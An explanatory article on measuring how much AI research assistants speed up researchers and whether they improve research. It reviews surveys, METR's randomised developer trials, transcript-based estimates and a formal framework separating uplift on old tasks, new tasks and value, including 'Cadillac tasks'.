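# Do AI Research Assistants Save Researchers Time, and Do They Improve Research?

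## What is claimed, and which quantity each claim measures

An AI research assistant is a language model that does part of a researcher's work. A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and code and produces new text or code in reply to instructions. A researcher can ask it questions in conversation, or use it as an agent that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026) reports that 58% of researchers in a survey by the publisher Elsevier had used AI tools for their work, up from 37% a year earlier.

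People disagree about how the use of AI assistants has affected research. Many researchers, and the companies that sell the models, say that work now goes several times faster. Critics say that papers now take less effort to produce but the ideas in them are no better. Both can be right, because the hours saved on a task and the value of the idea behind it are different quantities. Much of the disagreement comes from people citing a measurement of one as if it also measured the other.

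### What the assistant does in a project

At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, AI does least at the first stage of research, choosing a question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the text produced by its researchers' agents by phase of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the result, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. Researchers can also ask a model for open problems in a field or for flaws in a plan. A short conversation like this may matter a lot, but it adds very little to a count of output.

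Next comes the literature, the body of work that other people have already published. The model takes a question in plain words, finds papers that bear on it and summarises them, including papers whose authors used a different vocabulary for the same thing. Evans gives 61% for finding and summarising new studies, the commonest use in the Elsevier survey, and 51% for literature reviews. (Since only 58% had used AI at work at all, these are presumably shares of the users.)

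The reading sometimes leads to a guess. In mathematics this is a conjecture, a precise statement that someone suspects is true but nobody has proved. In an experimental science it is a hypothesis, a claim that an experiment could contradict. A model can propose dozens of guesses in a minute and do the tedious work of testing them on small cases, where many bad ones fail.

Then the researcher has to prove the conjecture or run the experiment. A machine learning experiment usually involves training a model at least twice, with one thing changed, and comparing the scores. Much of this work is coding, so agents write the code, start the runs, watch for crashes and plot the results. In mathematics, a model can now produce the whole proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that models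 can solve major open problems in many branches of the subject.

Checking comes next, and mathematicians have an unusually strong tool for it in formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean with every step explicit enough for a computer to verify. A proof that passes has no gap in its logic, though a person still has to read the opening statement to check that it expresses the intended theorem. Experiments have no equally strong check. A colleague must read the code, rerun it and look for ordinary mistakes, such as test questions that leaked into the training data. AI can help with this too, but the reading still takes a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

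The last stage is writing, where models draft sections, edit the English of non-native speakers, and help with grant applications. Evans gives 41% for grant proposals and 38% for papers and reports. The finished paper often appears first as a preprint, a version made public before peer review, commonly on the server arXiv. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers in the field to read the paper and advise the editors whether to publish it. A count of preprints therefore includes papers that a count of peer-reviewed papers would leave out because they have not passed review.

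### Six quantities

Time on one task is the simplest thing that AI might change. It is the number of hours from starting a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, to finishing it. If a job that used to take ten hours now takes two, the worker is five times faster at that job.

The benefit of doing a task faster depends on how valuable the task is. The value of a person's work is a judgement about everything they get done in, say, a month, and it is closer to what an employer or funder wants to know. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately, and defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. AI makes the dashboard quick to build, and building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the project may not need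 it much. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view for astronomers, treating productivity as the total scientific value that a group generates, of which papers per year are one part.

The pace of a research effort, whether in one laboratory, a company or a whole field, depends on more than the people in it. Machine-learning groups also need computing power (compute), and a group whose machines are already busy cannot run more experiments just because its code is ready sooner. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, because compute is one of many possible bottlenecks in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to judge research pace at Anthropic from outside the company.

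The number of papers is much easier to establish, which is one reason hiring and promotion committees rely on it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity in use: the number of papers, the share of citations (references from later papers) that the work attracts, performance on writing and coding tasks, novelty, and breakthroughs. A gain on one of these measures does not necessarily come with a gain on the others.

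People use "quality of ideas" to mean, roughly, whether a question was worth asking and whether the answer is new and right. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they use expert reviewers' ratings, citations some years later, or statistics on whether a paper combines earlier work in a way nobody had before instead. An important idea can score poorly on all of these measures for years.

Human understanding is what people can explain, teach and build on once the work is over. Results can come without it, since a proof may be correct and still not show its readers why the theorem holds. Tao and the other medallists called solving problems a "tool and proxy" for understanding. In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind rejected their objections to AI but agreed that the true value of mathematics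 lies in understanding. He also argued that what counts as understanding changes over time. Ntampaka and colleagues give a similar example of a student who has AI write the code for a project, finishes sooner and learns less about software.

### One invented project

Suppose a doctoral student, Ines, wants to know whether removing near-duplicate sentences from the training data makes small language models better at arithmetic. Without AI, the project would take her 60 working days: 12 to settle the question and read, 10 to write the code, 20 of waiting for runs on her lab's shared computers, 10 to interpret and check the results, and 8 to write the paper.

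With an agent she has the code in 2 days instead of 10. She then spends 3 days reading it, because she did not write it and has to be able to trust it. She also gets the agent to build a dashboard of interactive charts, which takes 1 day instead of 6. Not counting the reading, the code and dashboard take 3 days instead of 16, so she can truthfully say that AI makes her about five times faster at the things she uses it for.

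Ines's project takes 56 days instead of 60. Her supervisor gets the same paper four days earlier, plus a dashboard that two people use, so the value of her work has risen by a few per cent. The laboratory's pace has hardly changed, because its computers were already running day and night and the next student's experiments wait in the same queue. Ines publishes one paper, as she would have without the agent, and its idea is the one she chose before the agent wrote anything. She may understand her work slightly less well, since she has to look up the answer when a reviewer asks why the filter removed a tenth of the arithmetic examples.

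If Ines spent her four spare days splitting the results into two thinner papers, her paper count would double, but nothing else would improve. If a model had instead found an obscure paper in the first week that already answered her question, it would have saved her perhaps an hour of searching and most of three months of unnecessary research. A measurement of search time would include only the hour.

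### How anyone can tell what AI changed

The gains in this example are all differences between Ines's project and its counterfactual, the same project done without AI. In a real project, nobody can observe the counterfactual. Once Ines has working code, she cannot find out how long she would have taken to write it for the first time without AI. Studies of AI in research therefore have to estimate the counterfactual, and they differ mainly in how they do so.

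The easiest way to measure how much AI helped a researcher is to ask for her own estimate, called a self-report. Self-reports can rely heavily on memory. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, for example, staff estimated what percentage of their work had involved AI twelve months earlier. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for its account of how AI was changing work at the company. People know things about their own work that no log records, but they are poor at judging how long a job would have taken under conditions they did not experience.

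A randomised trial estimates AI's effect using random assignment instead of opinion. Chance decides which tasks or people get AI, so with enough of them, the two groups should not differ in any other way that matters. If one group then finishes sooner, AI is the likely reason. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial on 246 programming tasks for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Trials of this kind are expensive, and their results apply most reliably to the kinds of people, tasks and tools tested, which is a problem when the tools change every few months.

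Studies that don't assign AI use at random are prone to selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey replied, and they were probably keener on AI than the other 98%. Comparisons of users with non-users have a similar problem. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the preprints of authors who had apparently taken up AI with those of similar authors who had not. But researchers may take up AI because they already have several papers due, so AI may not be the cause of any difference in output.

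Claims from 2025 and 2026 differ both in the quantity they concern and in what, if anything, their makers measured.

| Who made the claim | What they measured | What they reported | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, survey of February–April 2026 | Self-reports of 349 technical workers | Median gain of 3 times in speed and 1.4 to 2 times in value | Time on tasks; value of one person's work |
| Anthropic, staff survey of August 2025 | Self-reports of 132 engineers and researchers | Average productivity gain of 50% | Value of one person's work, largely as volume of output |
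| OpenAI, September 2026 | Running time of agents, code written, experiments run | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" | Pace of a research effort |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, December 2025 | Preprints by authors whose abstracts show signs of AI use | 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN (mainly social science) | Number of papers |
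| Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, September 2026 | Nothing: a statement of judgement | AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics | Human understanding |

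## Time saved on a single task

Studies usually estimate time savings by comparing the average time for many tasks done with AI to the average for many similar tasks done without it, because nobody can observe how long a single task would have taken under the other condition. If the averages are 80 minutes with AI and 100 without, AI has cut the time by 20%, which means people work 1.25 times as fast. The difference between these two measures grows with the size of the effect. Cutting the time by 50% means people work twice as fast, and cutting it by 90% means they work ten times as fast.

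The average time saved depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose AI lengthens a one-hour task to an hour and a half and shortens a ten-hour task to eight hours. Total time falls from 11 hours to 9.5, a saving of 14%. But if each task's proportional change gets equal weight, using a geometric mean, tasks take about 10% longer with AI. Both figures are correct, but an employer who pays by the hour would want the 14%, while someone wondering whether AI will help with a typical task would want the 10%.

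### When to stop the clock

A bigger problem is deciding when a task has ended. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it unchecked after six minutes. The second analyst's measured saving is 84 minutes and the first's is 56, but someone else now has to find the second analyst's two errors, or will act on them.

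Lijo therefore wants studies to report errors next to minutes. When AI makes people faster but lets more mistakes through, one number combines the two:

break-even cost of a mistake = minutes saved per task ÷ extra mistakes per task

If an assistant saves 18 minutes a task but adds three mistakes per hundred tasks, it saves time overall as long as the average mistake takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03) to fix later. Lijo applied this break-even formula to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who had given business consultants a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. The break-even time was 47 minutes per extra wrong answer, not much longer than doing the whole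 task by hand.

Checking also limits how much time can be saved. OpenAI announced that models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its collection of professional assignments, roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure counts only the models' running time. An expert needs an average of 404 minutes to complete a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a finished attempt. Lijo points out that if a person reviews every output, the work can go at most about 3.6 times as fast with GPT-5, however good its drafts are.

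### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues dealt with much of this by having programmers work on their own projects, to those projects' usual standards. The 16 programmers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer first listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. Then a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on it. This produced 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5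 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and logged their own hours, including time spent on changes a reviewer later requested. Because the tasks were set before the coin flip, developers could not look more productive by splitting one task into several or by letting the model write longer code.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

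Lijo reanalysed the data METR released and found the same 19% slowdown. When tasks were compared by total hours instead of being weighted equally, the slowdown was 24%, or 34% without a correction for the slightly longer tasks that chance had assigned to the AI group. Allowing more cautiously for the small number of developers (16) widened the interval until it just included no effect. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but much stronger evidence that it did not speed them up by close to 20%. It also can't show how often AI helped, because no developer did the same task both with and without it. The data are consistent with AI having helped on 3% of tasks, but also with it having helped on 82%.

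The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reading the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and developers' unwritten knowledge of them, which the model lacked. They treat this part of the analysis as speculative because 246 tasks are too few to split into many groups.

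These results are for tools that are now several generations old, so the 19% figure doesn't show how an agent affects a programmer's speed in late 2026. The gap between the time people logged and the time they thought they had saved is harder to dismiss as out of date.

### Why work with AI feels faster than it is

Part of the reason may be that people mistake ease for speed. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tested this on 1,237 American adults with 24 small tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did them, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window. The predictions for working alone were almost exactly right. With AI, the tasks took nearly a minute longer than predicted, and overall no less time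 than working alone. But people who used AI rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who worked alone.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. On the easiest tasks, it slowed them down by ten seconds.

The tasks in these experiments take only a minute or two, so typing the question can take as long as answering it. That overhead hardly matters on a job that takes a day, and even in Yu and colleagues' experiment AI saved 26 seconds on the harder versions. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why people misjudge the time AI saves than of how badly a researcher would misjudge it on a long project. They suggest a reason that would also apply to long projects, which is that people have a lifetime of experience of how long they take to do things themselves,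 but much less of how long it takes to explain a task to a model and read the answer.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any subgroup in METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, so they seem to have learned the lesson. The wording of a question can also leave out some of the time lost to AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on coding agents, asked people how many hours their own tool had saved or lost them in the past week. Their answers exclude time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, which the survey asked about separately.

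### How far programming stands in for research

METR timed programming partly because it is easy to time, since the jobs are short and a reviewer decides when they are done. Researchers also program a lot, but usually under different conditions. Ines, the doctoral student in the earlier example, writes a small program from scratch, with tools she half knows, to answer one question, while the developers in the trial were maintaining huge old programs they knew thoroughly. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with substantial savings on small new projects and unfamiliar code, so the trial probably understates how much AI helped someone like Ines, even in early 2025.

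Checking code reduces the time saved. The projects in the trial had high standards and a second person to enforce them, and the code they accepted rarely contained mistakes. A good deal of research code never gets that kind of review, and an error in it can produce an interesting result instead of a crash. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), which is about the physical sciences, suggests that the slow step used to be writing code and is now verifying it. A study that measured time only until the script ran would miss most of the time spent on verification.

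People still use figures from other kinds of work, including programming, in arguments about research. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research in which AI agents do much of the work, cites a 55.8% time saving on a programming task with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and a 14% productivity gain in customer support. It acknowledges that neither study measured research. The Copilot task was to write a very basic web server that passed a set of visible tests. As Becker and colleagues point out, this task is not typical even of programming, and models were probably trained on a lot of similar code.

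### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers had moved on to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and the trial covered more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The method was much the same, but the pay fell from $150 an hour to $50. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned readers not to rely on them.

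Tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled the two groups and estimated a saving of 6%. The new developers' smaller gain is a little odd, because their projects included smaller and newer ones, where the first trial's caveats suggest AI would help more.

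METR (2026) thinks the true savings were larger, partly because of who took part. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI. By late 2025 a growing share of developers refused to, and those who refused were likely the ones who expected most from the tools. The lower pay also gave them less reason to accept this condition.

The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit before each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held some tasks back because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 27% overall. If she submits only the six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, and randomising those six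 cannot correct for the missing four.

Developers also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was.

Parallel agents caused a different problem. Developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Logging the whole wait makes AI look slow, while logging only the minutes spent typing makes it look fast, so this error doesn't necessarily bias the results in the direction METR suggests. But timing tasks one by one does miss any benefit of running several agents at once.

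No one knows how far off the results are. Based mainly on what participants told it, METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its own data very weak evidence about the size of the change. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the bias. TFD found that AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a gain of at least an hour, by 5% on other tasks, and by 25% for the developer who gained most. It then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing half resembled the best of what remained, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose those assumptions to favour a large effect and does not offer 20% as a best guess. However, the method can only fill the gap with tasks like the ones submitted, so if developers withheld 20-hour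 jobs that AI does in two hours, the estimate would miss those savings.

### Estimates from agents' transcripts

Researchers can estimate afterwards how long a task would have taken without AI, so nobody has to give up AI for the study. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026.

METR calculated each staff member's time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had sent at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents were running. To estimate the time without AI, METR used GPT-4o to shorten the transcripts and GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same output. Failed attempts, abandoned requests and time spent setting up agents counted as zero in this estimate. Dividing the time without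 AI by the time with AI gave a factor for each of the seven people, ranging from about 1.5 to about 13.

METR calls these factors a soft upper bound, and most of the known errors push them up. In a check against only 34 human estimates, GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and when they were wrong they were usually too long. The model judged each session separately, so it could count work that the next session undid. Its estimates also assumed a generally experienced engineer, while staff tend to do the jobs they are unusually quick at. METR asked several staff members for their own estimates on a few days, and all were lower than the model's, even though people usually overestimate how much time AI saves. The ten-minute windows can also undercount working time, because someone who spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing adds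 nothing to the recorded time.

Transcripts cover only the work people give Claude Code, which is the work they expect it to do well. In METR's example, a researcher codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends the other four hours in meetings, so the speedup over the whole day is 2.5 times. Some of the coding is also work that nobody would have done by hand, so the hours it would have taken don't count as time saved.

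The person with the highest time-savings factor also ran the most agents at once, at least 2.3 on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running several agents at once may save time in a way that one-at-a-time trials don't measure, or the second and third agents may get less useful jobs. METR can't tell which.

The research group Epoch AI has also used models to estimate how much engineering effort code written with AI would have taken without it. The group describes the implied time saving as an upper bound because, without AI, engineers would have built less, or something different.

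The follow-up trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the transcripts lack those on which it helps least. So for experienced programmers around the start of 2026, a saving of a few per cent is probably too low an estimate, and a factor of 13 is surely too high. The range between them is wide, and nobody has yet used both methods on the same people to narrow it.

### Studies of scientists

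Few equivalent figures exist for scientists. The largest randomised experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), measured how often preprints were revised, not how much time researchers saved. It randomly selected half of about 31,000 preprints posted on arXiv between January and June 2024 and emailed their authors a link to feedback that a language model had written on the manuscript. The other authors received nothing. Within a month, the papers with feedback had 12.55% more revised versions than those without.

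That is about 4.5 revisions per hundred papers instead of 4. Over the following year, the authors who had received feedback, and who had shown little sign of using AI before, also had slightly more AI-generated text in their abstracts. The experiment is good evidence that unrequested feedback from a model changes what some scientists do, although any email might have reminded a few of them about an unfinished paper. It does not show that the feedback saved them time, and because revising a paper takes hours, it presumably took up more of their time at first.

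*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports how long 13 climate scientists took to write a review with AI. Over five weeks in late 2025, they reviewed whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents, is stable. They worked in an editor built around Google's Gemini models, which drafted the outline and the first version of each section, found papers, and proposed revisions. After 104 versions, they had a report of about 8,000 words. The editor logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work for the whole group, and the scientists estimated that a comparable job would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

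These figures imply that the work went two to four times as fast, but only the 46.5 hours were recorded. No second group wrote the same report without AI, so the 100 to 200 hours are the participants' own guess at how long that would have taken, and METR's developers got the same kind of guess wrong. The guesses are also inconsistent. In the survey after the study, 38% of respondents put the speedup at seven times or more, which would mean over 320 hours for this report. The log could also miss reading and proofreading outside the editor, which a scientist remembering an earlier assessment may well include. And the scientists were co-authors of the paper, together with the Google DeepMind staff whose system they were judging. The case does show that a group of experts can produce a draft they are satisfied with in under 50 logged hours, and that they had to write more than half of its content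 themselves.

*Dr. Claw* (2026) compares a research tool of that name with general chatbots and with no AI, and finds shorter completion times with the tool. The comparison has a similar weakness, because the tool's times come from live logs while the times for the alternatives come from memory. The paper calls the comparison exploratory.

The clearest measurement of time saved comes from a much narrower task. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators each extracted information from two clinical-trial protocols, which set out how a trial will run. They filled in an empty spreadsheet for one protocol, and checked and corrected a spreadsheet that AI had already filled in for the other. The median time with AI was 90 minutes, which was 60 minutes (40%) less than by hand. That time includes checking the AI's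 entries, so the result is more trustworthy than one that counts only drafting time. However, the task was to find definite answers in a document, and scientists spend little of their week on work like that.

Randomised trials have also been run in laboratories, but they tend not to measure whether AI saves researchers time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for instance, tested whether a model helps beginners, rather than experienced biologists, with laboratory work, out of concern that AI could help people make biological weapons.

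Such trials are scarce partly because they are hard to run. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had conducted trials of what AI adds to human performance in biology, software and other fields. A company may change its model partway through a study. Participants in the group without AI can open a chatbot in another window. People also get better at using the tools, so results from this year's users may be a poor guide to next year's.

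### What METR would do instead

METR's February update listed six ways to continue its research, each with a drawback. The smallest change would be to run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with better pay. More people will agree to work without AI for a few days than for months, so fewer should refuse to take part or hold back their best tasks. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove some of the reasons to hold back particular tasks, but developers assigned to work without AI would have even more reason to leave. This design also needs many more participants, because differences in speed between programmers can be large enough to hide the effect of AI.

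Three other approaches do not require anyone to stop using AI. Observational data, such as transcripts, show what people do with agents in ordinary work, but the time that work would have taken without AI must still be estimated. Questionnaires reach far more people, and METR hopes that better wording and records of how people spend their time will make the answers more reliable. Evaluations test whether an agent can finish a task alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest round of evaluations, published in November. Evaluations avoid the problem of reluctant participants because they involve no people, but for the same reason they cannot measure how much of a person's time AI saves.

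The remaining option is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can withhold it. METR then has to choose the task, which loses the realism of people working on their own projects. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). It randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

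Both groups had a capable assistant, so participants had little reason to refuse. But the 1.8 measures the gain from replacing one model with a better one. Even if METR repeated the comparison with every new release and multiplied the results, it would not know how much faster people are with AI than without it, unless participants in at least one comparison agreed to do the task without AI.

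## Why faster tasks need not mean more valuable work

In METR's fixed-task experiment, everyone had to speed up the same script, so nobody could respond to a better model by working on something else. In ordinary research, people can choose their tasks, and they spend more of their time on those that AI has made faster. This shift is known as task substitution, and after a year they may be doing quite different work.

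Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would get done faster. They may be right, but a researcher can finish a week's tasks much faster with AI and still produce only slightly more work that anyone values.

### Three kinds of uplift

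Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a note published by METR, treat a working day like a shopping trip on which people spend hours instead of money. A person has a fixed number of hours and a choice of tasks, each of which takes a certain time, and picks the combination with the greatest total value. Then AI cuts the time that some tasks take, and the person picks again. The old tasks are the ones chosen before AI was available. The new tasks are the ones chosen afterwards, including any that still don't involve AI. Cunningham and Whitfill compare three ratios:

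- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time the old tasks took without AI, divided by the time they would take with it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it. This is what people usually mean by speed uplift.
- **Uplift in value** is the value of the new tasks divided by the value of the old ones, for the same working time.

Under certain assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

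uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose a researcher has 10 hours for two kinds of task, A and B, and each task takes an hour. The value of her work is √(A × B), where A and B are the numbers of each she completes, so she needs some of both. Without AI, she does best by completing five of each, for a value of 5.

AI then makes B four times faster. Her best plan is still to split her time equally, and she now completes 5 of A and 20 of B, with a value of √100 = 10, twice as much as before. Her old tasks would now take 5 + 1.25 = 6.25 hours instead of 10, an uplift of 1.6. Her new tasks would have taken 25 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5. She can truthfully say that she does 25 hours of work in 10, although the value of her work has only doubled.

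Value falls between the other two because she chose each plan over an available alternative. With AI, she could have kept doing equal numbers of A and B, 8 of each, for a value of 8, which is 1.6 times the old value. She chose a different plan, so it must be at least that good. Without AI, she could have done a smaller version of her new plan, 2 of A and 8 of B, for a value of 4. She chose 5 of each instead, so her old work was worth at least 4, and the increase to 10 is a gain of at most 2.5 times.

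The range widens quickly as AI gets better at B. METR works through speedups of 2 and 5, using the example of an engineer who writes documents and code. The other rows use the same formula.

| Speedup on task B | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
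| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

Economists face this problem when they measure the cost of living. A statistician can compare the cost of either last year's shopping basket or this year's at both years' prices. If some goods have become cheaper, last year's basket understates how much shoppers have gained, because they can now buy more of those goods. This year's basket overstates the gain, because it includes things they would not have bought at the old prices. METR traces these inequalities to work by the economist A. A. Konüs in 1924. When they are applied to research, the time a task takes replaces the price of a good.

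The two time measures can differ widely in real work. Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that the kind of paper he writes now would take him five times as long without AI. He now adds plots, code, numerical results and a deeper literature search because they have become so easy, but he still does the hardest part with pen and paper. If he rewrote one of his 2020 papers without these additions, he said, AI would not save him much time. His uplift is therefore about 5 on new tasks and not far above 1 on old tasks, so the uplift in value could be almost anything in between.

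The same gap may explain some of the disagreement between METR's studies. In the follow-up trial, METR (2026) found that many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do by hand, so the remaining tasks were probably closer to their old mix. The Claude Code transcripts contained only tasks that people had chosen to give to an agent. A small time saving in the trial and a large one in the transcripts could therefore both be roughly right.

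### When the order can fail

The inequalities hold for people who use their time as well as they can and know how much AI speeds up each task. METR points out that people act on the speedup they believe they are getting, which the developers in its first trial badly misjudged. Someone who wrongly thinks that AI is best at proofs will do more proofs, and may do less of the work that AI does speed up. Her uplift on new tasks could then be lower than on old ones. People may also use an agent that slows them down today so that they are good at using it next year. There is also no natural way to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

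Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. They need this assumption partly because "twice as valuable" has a clear meaning only if value comes in units, such as profit or number of papers. For other kinds of value, they ask how long a person would need, without AI, to produce something as valuable as her new work. The researcher in the example would need 20 hours, doing 10 of each task, compared with 10 hours with AI, so her uplift in value is again 2. If doubling the work does not double its value, the two methods can give different answers.

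### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading when people start doing things they never did before. METR calls a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task", and such a job adds much less value than the time saving suggests. The image appears in an earlier draft, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026). If the price of a Cadillac falls to that of a Toyota, a family that would have bought the Toyota gets a nicer car for the same money. But the family gains less than the difference between the old prices, because it was never willing to pay that much extra for a Cadillac.

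Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends one of them building a dashboard with AI. The dashboard would have taken her 20 hours by hand, but it is worth only as much as one ordinary hour of her work. Without AI, the week's tasks would take 39 + 20 = 59 hours, so her measured speed uplift is 59/40, or about 1.5. Her uplift in value is 1, meaning no gain. In a more extreme example from METR, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That alone produces a speed uplift of 3.9.

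The estimate of 1 for her uplift in value depends on what the dashboard is worth. She didn't build dashboards when they took 20 hours, but she builds one now, so it is probably worth at least one hour of her ordinary work and less than 20. Her uplift in value could therefore be anywhere from 1 to about 1.5. Calling the dashboard a Cadillac task means judging that it is worth little more than one hour.

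Cunningham and Whitfill give a real example with somewhat better evidence. One of them began building apps for his own use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but they argue that the gain in value was modest, since he had built almost no such apps before. He hadn't bothered even after Cursor and Claude Opus 4 reduced the work. This is better evidence than his not building them when they took months, because it means the apps weren't worth even the smaller effort.

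They suggest that Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while economic growth remains modest. This is plausible, but slow adoption or workers overestimating their gains could also explain the gap.

It is unclear how much AI-assisted work consists of Cadillac tasks. METR (2026) cites a survey of Anthropic's staff in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have been done otherwise. METR also looked at eight pull requests (proposed changes to code) from one of its own staff, a very small sample. Without AI, that person would not have made 3.5 of them, which accounted for about 47% of the time the work would have taken by hand. Both figures count everything that AI made worth doing, so they include valuable new work as well as Cadillac tasks.

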